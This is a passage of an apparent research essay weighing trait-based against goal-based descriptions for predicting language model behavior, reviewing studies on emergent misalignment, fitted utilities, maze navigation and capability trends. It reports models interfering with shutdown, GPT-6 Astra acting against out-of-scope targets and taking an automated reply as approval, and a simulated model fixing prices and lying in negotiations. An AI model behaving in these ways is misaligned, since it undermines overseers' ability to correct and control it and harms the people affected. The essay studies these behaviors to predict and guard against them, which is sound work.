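Training on good behavior in one area can also improve behavior in others. Wang and colleagues further trained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to only 0.5%, even though health was unrelated to the original problem. The character description can explain this, since sound medical advice is evidence of a decent adviser.

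### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalize the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic. They propose that as a language model learns to predict text, it learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose personality largely determines what users see.

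This gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. If developers train a model to answer request x with y, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states. No obvious goal connects the two, but someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country at one point had 38 states.

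A character has both traits and goals, so the hypothesis does not by itself favor traits over goals. Marks and colleagues include the Assistant's preferences and goals in its personality, and they mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that nothing besides a character is pursuing an outcome.

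They are unsure whether that strong form is true, and one of their examples shows how it could be false. Suppose developers train a model to keep users talking for as long as possible. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, becoming a flatterer for one person and a provocateur for another. None of these characters would need to care how long the conversation lasts. An observer who knew the current character's traits could predict its next reply, but would need the description "keeps users talking" to predict which character appears next.

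One of their experiments fits a preference about outcomes better than it fits a simple trait. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user announces that a coin toss will decide the model's next task. Heads meant a dice puzzle, one of the tasks the model had earlier shown a preference for, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water, one of the tasks it most disliked. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the text, with the sides swapped in half of them, the model favored the side that led to the task it preferred. Before its training as an assistant, the same network usually gave each side about 50%.

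"Refuses harmful requests" predicts what the Assistant will do when it gets a harmful request, but not how a coin will land in the *user's* part of the text. A preference between the tasks correctly predicts which way the coin tends to land. This is an unusual kind of maximizing, though, because writing "heads" doesn't make a real coin land heads. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle whether something outside the Assistant has preferences.

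A more serious worry is that an observer can explain away the hypothesis's failures. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then immediately said that it was correct. Few human characters do this. Marks and colleagues attribute such behavior to a network that is trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the ability, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so gives a character the wrong figure. They may well be right, but an observer who can call any surprising answer a failed portrayal is like someone who rescues a goal by inventing strange beliefs for the agent. To make the hypothesis testable, the observer has to say beforehand which mistakes the network cannot avoid.

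The hypothesis makes some predictions that could turn out to be false. Developers sometimes want a model to keep its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts, secret. They could train it to say that it cannot reveal the instructions, or to claim falsely that it doesn't know them. Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to make the false claim will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. If we instead describe the model as having the goal of keeping its system prompt secret, we would predict that it will lie about the prompt but not about unrelated subjects. An experimenter could train a model to make the false claim, ask it hundreds of questions on other subjects, and check both predictions against the same answers.

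### What models say about themselves

An easy way to find out a model's traits is to ask it, as psychologists do with questionnaires. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, checked whether the answers predict behavior. They took statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as statements about giving advice. They turned each statement into several realistic dilemmas, for a final set of 2,357. Ten people gave their opinion on each dilemma, and each of 25 language models answered it 20 times in its own words. Another model sorted these answers into two opposing courses of action.

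For the comparison with self-ratings, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model might otherwise just repeat the socially approved answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The ratings often ranked the models incorrectly too, so a model that rated itself more assertive than another was not reliably more assertive.

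The models also answered very consistently. Even when people were evenly divided over a dilemma, a model typically gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its 20 answers. This makes a model easy to predict in a dilemma it has already answered, but it doesn't show that the model will lean the same way in the next one. Similarly, psychologists found that schoolchildren's honesty on one test predicted little about their honesty on a different kind of test.

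*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by testing models' behavior instead of their advice. Models trained to follow instructions described their own personalities stably and coherently, but these descriptions did not reliably predict how the models behaved in tasks involving, for example, risk-taking and sycophancy. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its self-description as intended but had little or no consistent effect on its behavior.

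Both studies are evidence against using *self-reported* traits to predict a model's behavior, but neither shows that traits estimated from behavior would predict poorly. Taubenfeld and colleagues generated 16 dilemmas from each statement, so a researcher could test this by estimating a model's impulsiveness from ten of them and predicting its answers to the other six. The result would still only concern advice to users. A model that tells someone to book a holiday without checking their savings might be careful when using tools itself.

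### Fitting a utility function to a model

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to describe language models by the outcomes they prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required it to answer only "A" or "B".

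Their model of these choices gives each outcome a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a spread, σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best fit the observed choices.

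Researchers can also use these values to predict how the model will choose between pairs that nobody has shown it. Suppose the best-fitting averages are 1.0 for the parrot, 0.2 for a coffee mug and −0.5 for three hours of translating legal documents, each with a spread of 0.5. The formula gives an 87% chance that the model will pick the parrot over the mug and an 84% chance that it will pick the mug over the translating. It also gives a 98% chance that the model will pick the parrot over the translating, even if the researchers never asked about that pair.

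The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of these pairs (about 7%), 20 times per pair and ten times in each order, and fitted utilities to its choices. They then used the utilities to predict which outcome the model would favor in held-out pairs. For GPT-4o, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to coin tosses.

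That is well above chance, but chance is a weak baseline because many of the pairs are probably easy. A short rule such as "prefers good news for many people to small gifts" might predict a large share of them, but Mazeika and colleagues did not score such a rule. Every outcome in the held-out pairs had also appeared in other pairs. The utilities consist of an average and a spread for each of 500 outcomes, so they can't predict choices that involve any other outcome.

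Gambles are a better test of new situations. If GPT-4o maximizes expected utility, its utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between its utilities for $100 and for nothing. Mazeika and colleagues measured models' utilities for such gambles from their choices and compared them with the values implied by expected utility. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for instance from a description of an upcoming election. The goal description extends to options that were not on the original list, much as McFadden's estimates extended to a train that nobody had ridden.

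The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well below 92%, but picking one item out of many is harder than picking one out of two. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, named the highest-utility option 36.6% of the time.

### Does coherence rise with scale?

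Across 23 models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of about 0.76. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. They conclude that models acquire real value systems as they grow.

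Part of the trend may come from models getting better at reading the question. Suppose a small model always answers "A", whatever the options are. Each outcome comes first in half of the questions, so the model picks each one half the time, just as a model with no preferences would. As models improve, this habit should fade and their preferences will appear to grow stronger, even if their values haven't changed. Other research suggests that larger models can become less coherent on hard tasks, so better-ordered answers to short questions may not carry over to long ones.

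Another criticism concerns wording. Taubenfeld and colleagues warn that models' answers in general depend heavily on how a question is phrased and what form the answer must take, so they let models answer freely. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, replacing "A" and "B" with other labels, and placing the question after long stretches of unrelated programming work. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

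These checks deal with superficial changes, but every variant still made the model choose between two outcomes, with no way to say that it had no preference or that the question was a bad one. This matters most for the study's best-known finding, that GPT-4o's choices imply trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that the same model may deny valuing some countries' people more if asked directly. So "values lives unequally" predicts its forced choices, but "treats people equally" may better predict what it says in conversation. Neither description has been tested on how GPT-4o would divide medical supplies between two hospitals.

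An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to showing whether the fitted utilities guide behavior. The researchers trained the model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, it named the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% after. If its utilities had fully controlled its free answers, both figures should have been much higher. The training changed what the model picks when it must choose between A and B, but seems to have changed the rest of its behavior less predictably.

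### A goal in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a language model in mazes, where it had to work toward an outcome rather than just choose one on paper. The researchers rotated the mazes, reflected them, flipped them along a diagonal and swapped the start with the goal. If the model, OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20B, had only learned habits tied to particular directions, such as "start by going right", these changes should have hurt its performance. None of them made a statistically significant difference, as the description "tries to reach the goal square" correctly predicted.

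The goal description predicted the model's steps less well as the mazes became harder. With no inner walls, the model always took a best step. In the densest mazes, where only one route leads to the goal, it did so 66.6% of the time. If a goal description gives the best step that probability and divides the rest equally among the other three, its log loss is about 1.00 nats per step, compared with 1.39 for random guessing. This is still better than guessing, but by much less than in an open grid.

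The approximate maps that the researchers recovered from the model's internal activity often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real maze were right according to these maps. This suggests that many of the model's errors came from mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

But overall, the recovered maps did not predict the model's steps better than the real maze did. In 11-by-11 mazes, 84.1% of its steps were best steps in the real maze, and only 77.3% were best steps in the recovered map. The maps explain some of the model's errors, but they mispredict many of the steps it got right. They are also blurred, and they may not capture what the model uses to choose its steps. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity at a single layer, the model's choices did not change.

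A simple disposition could also compete with the goal as a predictor of the model's moves. In an open grid, "steps closer to the goal in a straight line" predicts the same moves as "takes the shortest route to the goal". The predictions differ when a wall forces the model to walk away from the goal first, which happens often in dense mazes and hardly ever in open ones. The model made more errors in dense mazes, as it would if it were partly following the simpler rule. The study does not score that rule, so it does not show which description predicts the model's moves better.

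It does include one clear failure of the pure goal description. The model was drawn to a key that opened nothing, as an earlier comparison of scores showed. The researchers suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress, a disposition left over from its training text.

### Refusing to be switched off

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that several language models sometimes interfered with attempts to switch them off before they had finished a task.

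These models may want to keep running, or they may have been trying to follow instructions and misjudged whether finishing the task mattered more than allowing the shutdown. The two explanations predict different behavior when somebody states clearly that the shutdown comes first. A model that wants to keep running has as much reason to interfere as before, while one that follows instructions as it understands them should now let itself be switched off.

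In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind clarified the instructions, and the models they tested stopped interfering with shutdown. Suppose that "wants to keep running" gives interference a probability of 0.8 under clear instructions and "follows instructions" gives it 0.05. Each time a model complies, the evidence favors the second description by about 1.6 nats. Repeating the same test on the same model adds much less each time, because a model that wanted to survive might have recognized the test and behaved well throughout.

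Palisade later reported, however, that some models still interfered in some cases when explicitly told not to. The rate depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions were worded, and on how far they suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. "Follows clear instructions" therefore needs exceptions for some models, and "wants to keep running" does not easily explain why wording matters so much, unless the wording changes what the model wants. A third explanation, based on the persona selection model and again fitted only after the fact, is that talk of survival evokes the AIs of science fiction, which tend to resist being switched off.

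The trait "follows instructions" and the goal "brings about whatever the user wants most" predict the same compliance, so the dispute isn't simply between traits and goals. Where models complied with the clarified instructions, their compliance is evidence against one particular goal, self-preservation, in those models.

### Predictions made beforehand

None of these studies compared how well a trait and a goal predicted the same unseen cases. Research on emergent misalignment did not test a goal as an alternative, and *Utility Engineering* compared its utilities only with coin tosses. The maze study compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. In the dispute over shutdown, researchers came close to testing the two descriptions against each other but did not assign probabilities. The table therefore shows only how each description did on its own. Most of the results also come from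 models that developers have since replaced.

| New situation | Description | Prediction before the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions after training on insecure code | Trait: has taken on a bad character | None on record, and surveyed experts missed it | Broad misalignment |
| Dilemmas that divide people (Taubenfeld and colleagues) | Traits: the models' ratings of themselves | Little impulsive advice | Most models gave impulsive advice over half the time |
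| Untested pairs of familiar outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Goal: fitted utilities | Which outcome the model would pick | Right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o |
| Open questions (Mazeika and colleagues) | Goal: fitted utilities | The option with the highest utility | Right just over 60% of the time for the largest models |
| A coin toss in the user's text (Marks and colleagues) | Goal: preferences between tasks, measured earlier | A lean toward the preferred task | A strong lean in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
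| Rotated and reflected mazes | Goal: reach the goal square | Equally good performance | No significant difference |
| A maze with a useless key | Goal: reach the goal square | No interest in the key | The model picked it up in 17% of runs |
| Clear instructions to allow shutdown | Goal: keep running | Continued interference | It stopped in Google DeepMind's tests and sometimes continued in Palisade's |
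| Clear instructions to allow shutdown | Trait: follows instructions as it understands them | No interference | The same results, so right for some models and not for others |

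## Does greater capability favor the outcome-maximizing description?

A description that fits today's language models may not fit more capable ones, which many people in AI safety expect to look more like maximizers. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so its behavior should be closer to the best way of achieving whatever it wants. It also has more options, and a goal ranks all of them, while a rule written for the old options may not cover the new ones.

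### Fewer mistakes and more options

The formula for noisy choice that McFadden and MacDermott and colleagues both use makes the point about mistakes exact. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, and the better one is worth one more unit of utility to it. It picks the better option with probability

P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)),

where β is the rationality parameter. The probability is 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. An observer who knows the agent's utilities can therefore predict it more accurately as it improves. The average log loss per choice falls from 0.58 nats to 0.19, while tossing a coin would lose 0.69. Over 100 choices, the goal description leads chance by about 11 nats at the lower level of ability and 50 at the higher one.

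Trait descriptions also predict an agent better when it makes fewer mistakes. An assistant that tries never to lie may still thank a user for a "great question" that it considers a poor one. A more capable assistant would catch more of these slips, so "does not assert what it believes to be false" would predict its behavior better. Fewer mistakes favor the goal description only if the agent was already pursuing an outcome.

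The argument from new options is stronger. Suppose an agent has ten options and follows a rule that forbids four of them. The rule gives each of the other six a probability of 1/6, so its loss is 1.79 nats whichever one the agent takes. A goal description that ranks one option a unit above the other nine gives that option a probability of 69% when β is 3, for a loss of 0.37 nats if the agent takes it. If the agent instead has 1,000 options and the rule forbids 400, the rule's loss rises to 6.40 nats and the goal description's to 3.93, so the difference between them grows from 1.42 nats to 2.47. If β also rose to 8, the goal description's loss would be only 0.29 nats.

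Forethought gives an example of a dangerous gap in a rule. A general who is planning a coup tells the AI in charge of building a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and able to break the law. The AI itself obeys the law, but nobody has forbidden it to create other AIs that don't, so it does as he asks. "Obeys the law" described this AI correctly but did not predict what it would do once it could build other AIs. "Keeps the number of broken laws as low as possible" would have predicted that it would refuse. A developer could add a clause about building other AIs, but would have to think of the case first.

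### Do the mistakes become rarer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what kind of mistakes models make as they become more capable. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that comes from consistently giving the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from answering differently each time. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern.

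The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and fixed software bugs. Error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the study compared different answers to the same science question. Answers that took longer than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much less consistent.

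In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy.

A model can become more incoherent while performing better, because incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40 on hard questions, half from bias and half from variance, and a large model has an error of 0.10, with 0.03 from bias and 0.07 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 70%, but variance has fallen by about two-thirds. "Tries to give the right answer" predicts the large model better than the small one, even though more of the large model's remaining mistakes look random. The Qwen3 models became more accurate with size, and their accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. This agrees with the error-reduction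 argument, as does the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that fitted utilities predict the short choices of larger models better. The results count against the idea that capable models fail mainly by consistently pursuing some other goal.

Longer tasks have the opposite effect. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. If it improves to 99.9%, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually builds up in this way unless something corrects it. When they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

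They also trained small networks to imitate, one step at a time, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks seem to have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

All the language models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can keep to an objective for much longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given the single objective of gaining control of part of a simulated company network. It succeeded in every completed run, and the median run took 42.6 hours. The test had a narrow goal and no human defenders, and it doesn't show how Astra fails. But a model can evidently take a long series of actions without drifting from its objective.

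Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. This is a fair warning against assuming that a model will maximize by default. But the same argument applies to perfect honesty, since almost all possible systems would lie at least sometimes. Training has to produce either property, and their rarity among possible systems doesn't show which is easier to produce.

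The paper also contains a version of the error-reduction argument that should worry developers more. It divides bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. As capability grows, variance and the first gap may both shrink toward zero. The remaining error would come from rewarding the wrong thing. The paper's tasks had clear right answers, so its experiments could not show this happening. If it does happen, "maximizes what training rewarded" will predict very capable models well, even where "maximizes what the developers wanted" predicts them badly because the two goals differ.

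### Being confidently wrong

The same formula gives the penalty for a wrong goal. Suppose an observer has fitted a utility function to an agent's familiar choices, and the function wrongly rates a new option one unit above an old one. When the agent takes the old option, the goal description loses 1.3 nats if β is 1 and 3.0 nats if β is 3.

Suppose a delivery company's route-planning program minimizes fuel use, but an observer thinks it minimizes travel time. On city streets the shortest route is best for both, so the observer's predictions come true. Then a motorway opens that is quicker but longer, so it uses more fuel. The observer predicts that the program will take the motorway. An unreliable version would sometimes do so by mistake, but an excellent version almost never would, so improving the program makes this prediction less accurate.

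The description therefore has to be more accurate when the agent is more capable. When β is 1, the goal description beats a coin toss on new choices if the agent takes the option the description ranks higher more than 62% of the time. When β is 3, the agent has to take that option more than 79% of the time.

Observers can protect themselves by separating how reliable the agent is from how sure they are about its goal. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the ranking is the wrong way round should give the higher-ranked option a probability of 86% rather than 95%. This raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.15 nats if the ranking is right, but lowers it from 3.0 to 2.0 if it is wrong. As an agent improves, the observer can safely raise β for familiar choices, but needs further reason to trust the goal before raising it equally for new ones.

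Trait descriptions aren't safer by default. The trait "takes the shortest route" would have predicted the delivery program's behavior correctly, but "takes the quickest road" would have failed, as the goal did. An observer who gives a rule a probability of 95% loses 3.0 nats when the agent breaks it, whether the rule describes a trait or a goal.

### Catastrophes that nobody has observed

Sometimes nobody can safely test whether the ranking is right. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) draws on Dennett to propose that people stop debating whether an AI system "is" an agent and ask how well they can predict it by treating it as one. Rohin Shah replied that this approach cannot support the usual warnings about AI.

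According to those warnings, an AI will behave in some new way after its release and cause human extinction. The usual explanation is that it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behavior, Shah says, people who give this explanation also need to explain why the stance would keep working in a situation that involves human extinction. It has worked in the situations people have observed, and none of those did.

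Suppose an AI has completed thousands of tasks, and "maximizes the number of tasks completed" predicts nearly everything it did. Taken literally, this goal implies that the AI would kill people if that let it complete more tasks. "Completes as many tasks as it can by ordinary means" fits the record equally well without implying this. Any score based on the record will be the same for both descriptions, except for a penalty of a few bits for the second one's extra words. That penalty favors the more alarming description, but it would be strange to decide whether to expect a catastrophe based on a few bits.

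The objection weakens claims about reassuring traits just as much. If an assistant has never had the chance to take control of anything important, the description "does not seize power" has not been tested either.

jbkjr's answer is to ask more of the description. An observer can insist that it predict well out of distribution, in addition to fitting what has already happened. A description that does so will probably have to match the causes of the behavior quite closely, so the observer needs assumptions about how the system works and what its training tends to produce. On this view, those assumptions explain *why* a goal description will carry over to new cases, and the intentional stance still explains what people mean by a goal. Shah agreed with all of this. His own list of what could fill the gap includes details of the mechanism, trends in measured behavior and the kinds of solution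 that training favors.

Another reply to the post mentions a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because a magnet controls it. The description "wants to reach the target" may predict the ball's movement while the magnet stays in place. Someone who knows about the magnet can also predict when the ball will stop behaving that way, which nobody could learn by watching the ball alone.

Tests that gradually approach the dangerous case can supply part of what Shah asks for. An observer could fit a description to situations where little is at stake, use it to predict situations where more is, and keep raising the stakes. If the description has succeeded in all eight new kinds of situation tried so far, the rule of succession (which Orseau and colleagues also use for their triangle) gives it a 90% chance of succeeding in a ninth. But that estimate is valid only if the ninth kind is drawn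 at random from the same source as the others. A situation in which an AI could escape all human control differs from every safe test in the respect that matters most, so there I would trust knowledge of the mechanism over any number of successful predictions at lower stakes.

 

### Does a trained character last?

Anyone who predicts a future AI's behavior from its present character needs a similar reason to think that character will survive. Competition between companies might remove it. Forethought calls this the core counterargument to its own view that AI character matters. Companies competing for customers may all end up building AIs that are as helpful as possible, refuse nothing in some settings, such as military ones, and perhaps flatter their users. Or they may let each customer choose a character. Users can also ignore an AI's objections, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking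 parts or retrain the model. AI behavior would then depend mostly on what companies and users want.

Forethought grants that these pressures are strong but thinks they leave a lot of room for choice. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and there may be only a handful of leading AI developers, or even one. Users often don't know exactly what they want. For example, someone who asks an AI how to vote might be happy with many kinds of answer. Early choices could also shape later demand, since people used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified by one without them, while people used to obedient tools will expect obedience.

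Market competition has the least influence on how an AI behaves in rare situations. Constitutional crises happen too rarely for customers to choose an AI by how it behaves in one, so competition would not remove a trait that matters only in a crisis. This strengthens the case for traits in the situations where prediction is hardest. But because these situations are rare, nobody would notice if the AI had never had the trait.

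Even if competition gradually removes traits, the resulting agent need not be a maximizer. An AI that does whatever its user asks has a simple disposition, "follows instructions", but its behavior changes from user to user. No single ranking of outcomes would predict that behavior well unless the ranking referred to the users' wishes.

Competition affects which AIs companies build, but a separate worry is that a single AI's character will change as it becomes more intelligent. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, accepts for the sake of argument that training a language model selects a character, and grants that Claude's character seems good at present. It objects that models have no text by or about a real superintelligence to learn from. A superintelligence would face choices involving ideas no human has had. The post illustrates this with made-up words, asking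 what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge".

People who became much wiser would also have to extend their values to new ideas, but they would do it through the same untidy process that gave them those values. A model would extend its values by earning rewards for solving programming and mathematics problems. The post argues that this different process will lead to different values. A comment on the post compares this to shooting a paintball at a wall in the dark and having a friend later shoot an arrow at the same wall, in which case the arrow will probably miss the paint.

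The post also describes two ways a character can affect what a model does. Suppose a robot is making coffee and a baby is between it and the machine. A robot with a kind character might never think of kicking the baby out of the way, or might consider doing so and reject the idea. Later training makes the robot's model better at both coming up with actions and choosing between them. If that training rewards only making the coffee, it does nothing to preserve either safeguard.

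One reply to the post predicts that the motives and quirks strengthened by training will mostly persist. The model would not at some point discover that it is superintelligent and have to guess how a superintelligence behaves. A character that only pretended to be virtuous might behave very differently once it had power, but its values would have been bad all along. Another reply points out that current models don't seem to draw conclusions about the long-run future from being rewarded for good code, so a model could become an excellent programmer without any change in its motives.

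A third reply is that a model trained in this way behaves as the original character would when it happened to do well, because training reinforces the best of the attempts the character was already making. The best of 64 attempts, for example, is something the character had a reasonable chance of producing anyway. This seems right for one round of training, but over thousands of rounds, each starting from the result of the last, the model could move a long way from anything the original character would have done.

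People mainly disagree about whether training a model to solve problems also changes the standards by which it chooses between actions. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o shows that narrow training can change those standards, but that model was trained on flawed code. Training that rewards only correct solutions to legitimate problems might not change a good character.

Neither side of this dispute is clearly predicting a maximizer. One pessimistic commenter on the post expects later versions of Claude to remain partly incoherent characters with conflicting drives, as people are. The commenter is most confident that the drive to write code for Anthropic will last, and that drive is closer to a disposition than to a ranking of outcomes.

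### A more capable model that went out of scope

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra acted against targets it was not permitted to act against in simulated security tests more often than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did.

A defender of the goal description can say that both models were trying to complete the task and Astra had more ways to do it. A defender of the trait description can say that both had the same weak disposition to stay within scope, and that Sol's lack of skill hid this. Sol had failed every run on the simulated company network that Astra broke into each time. Suppose two models attempt something forbidden in a third of runs, and one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the other in 20%. The first will complete the forbidden act in 30% of runs and the second in about 7%, even though they are equally disposed to attempt it. Counting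 attempts as well as successes would help, but a model that predicts it will fail may not make the attempt.

Astra's requests for permission are equally ambiguous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked before acting, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Both a deferential character and a maximizer that expected approval to make its task easier would ask for permission.

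The trend is also uncertain. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But in its report on the previous generation, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a simulation. Each new model differs from the last in its training as well as its ability, so comparing two of them can't show the effect of capability alone.

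### People who gain money or power

Researchers can't make people much more intelligent, but some have studied what happens when people gain money or power, which give them more options.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Because chance decides who wins, differences between winners and other players show the effect of the money. Winners earned modestly less from work. The reduction began immediately, persisted, and was similar across age, education and sex. The researchers' model implies that each extra krona reduces remaining lifetime earnings by 0.17 kronor at age 20 and 0.04 at age 60.

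"Works only out of financial need" would have predicted a larger reduction in work after a big prize, and "is hard-working", taken as a fixed habit, would have predicted no reduction. A goal that includes both spending and free time fits best because it predicts a modest, lasting reduction. But the researchers chose their model's settings to match the data, and for the 60-year-old, "keeps working as before" is nearly as accurate.

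The goal description does worse when the agent is a couple. If a husband and wife pooled their money and maximized one utility function, how much each of them earned after a lottery win should not depend on which of them had bought the ticket. But Cesarini and colleagues found that earnings fell more for winners than for their spouses.

Power seems to make some dispositions easier to see. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues reported five experiments in which they gave some participants a sense of power, for instance by assigning them a powerful role. These participants' ideas were less influenced by the examples they saw, and their stated attitudes conformed less to other people's. In a negotiation, their own general inclination to cooperate or compete influenced them more, relative to their opponent's reputation.

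These results support describing powerful people by what they are like rather than by the situation they are in. They are less useful for distinguishing traits from goals, because an inclination to cooperate can be written as a utility function over what each side receives. Some of the experiments relied on priming, in which a memory or a few words are supposed to change how people act, and psychologists have failed to reproduce many priming effects from that period. Feeling powerful briefly in a laboratory may also affect people differently than holding real power for years.

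If the results hold, power can change how people behave without changing their character. Suppose a junior clerk never contradicts her boss. She may be agreeable or afraid of losing her job, and both descriptions fit her record. If she is promoted above him, the first description predicts that she will keep deferring to him, and the second predicts that she will start to disagree. An AI that defers to its developers while they can retrain it presents the same problem, except that they may be unable to take back any power it gains.
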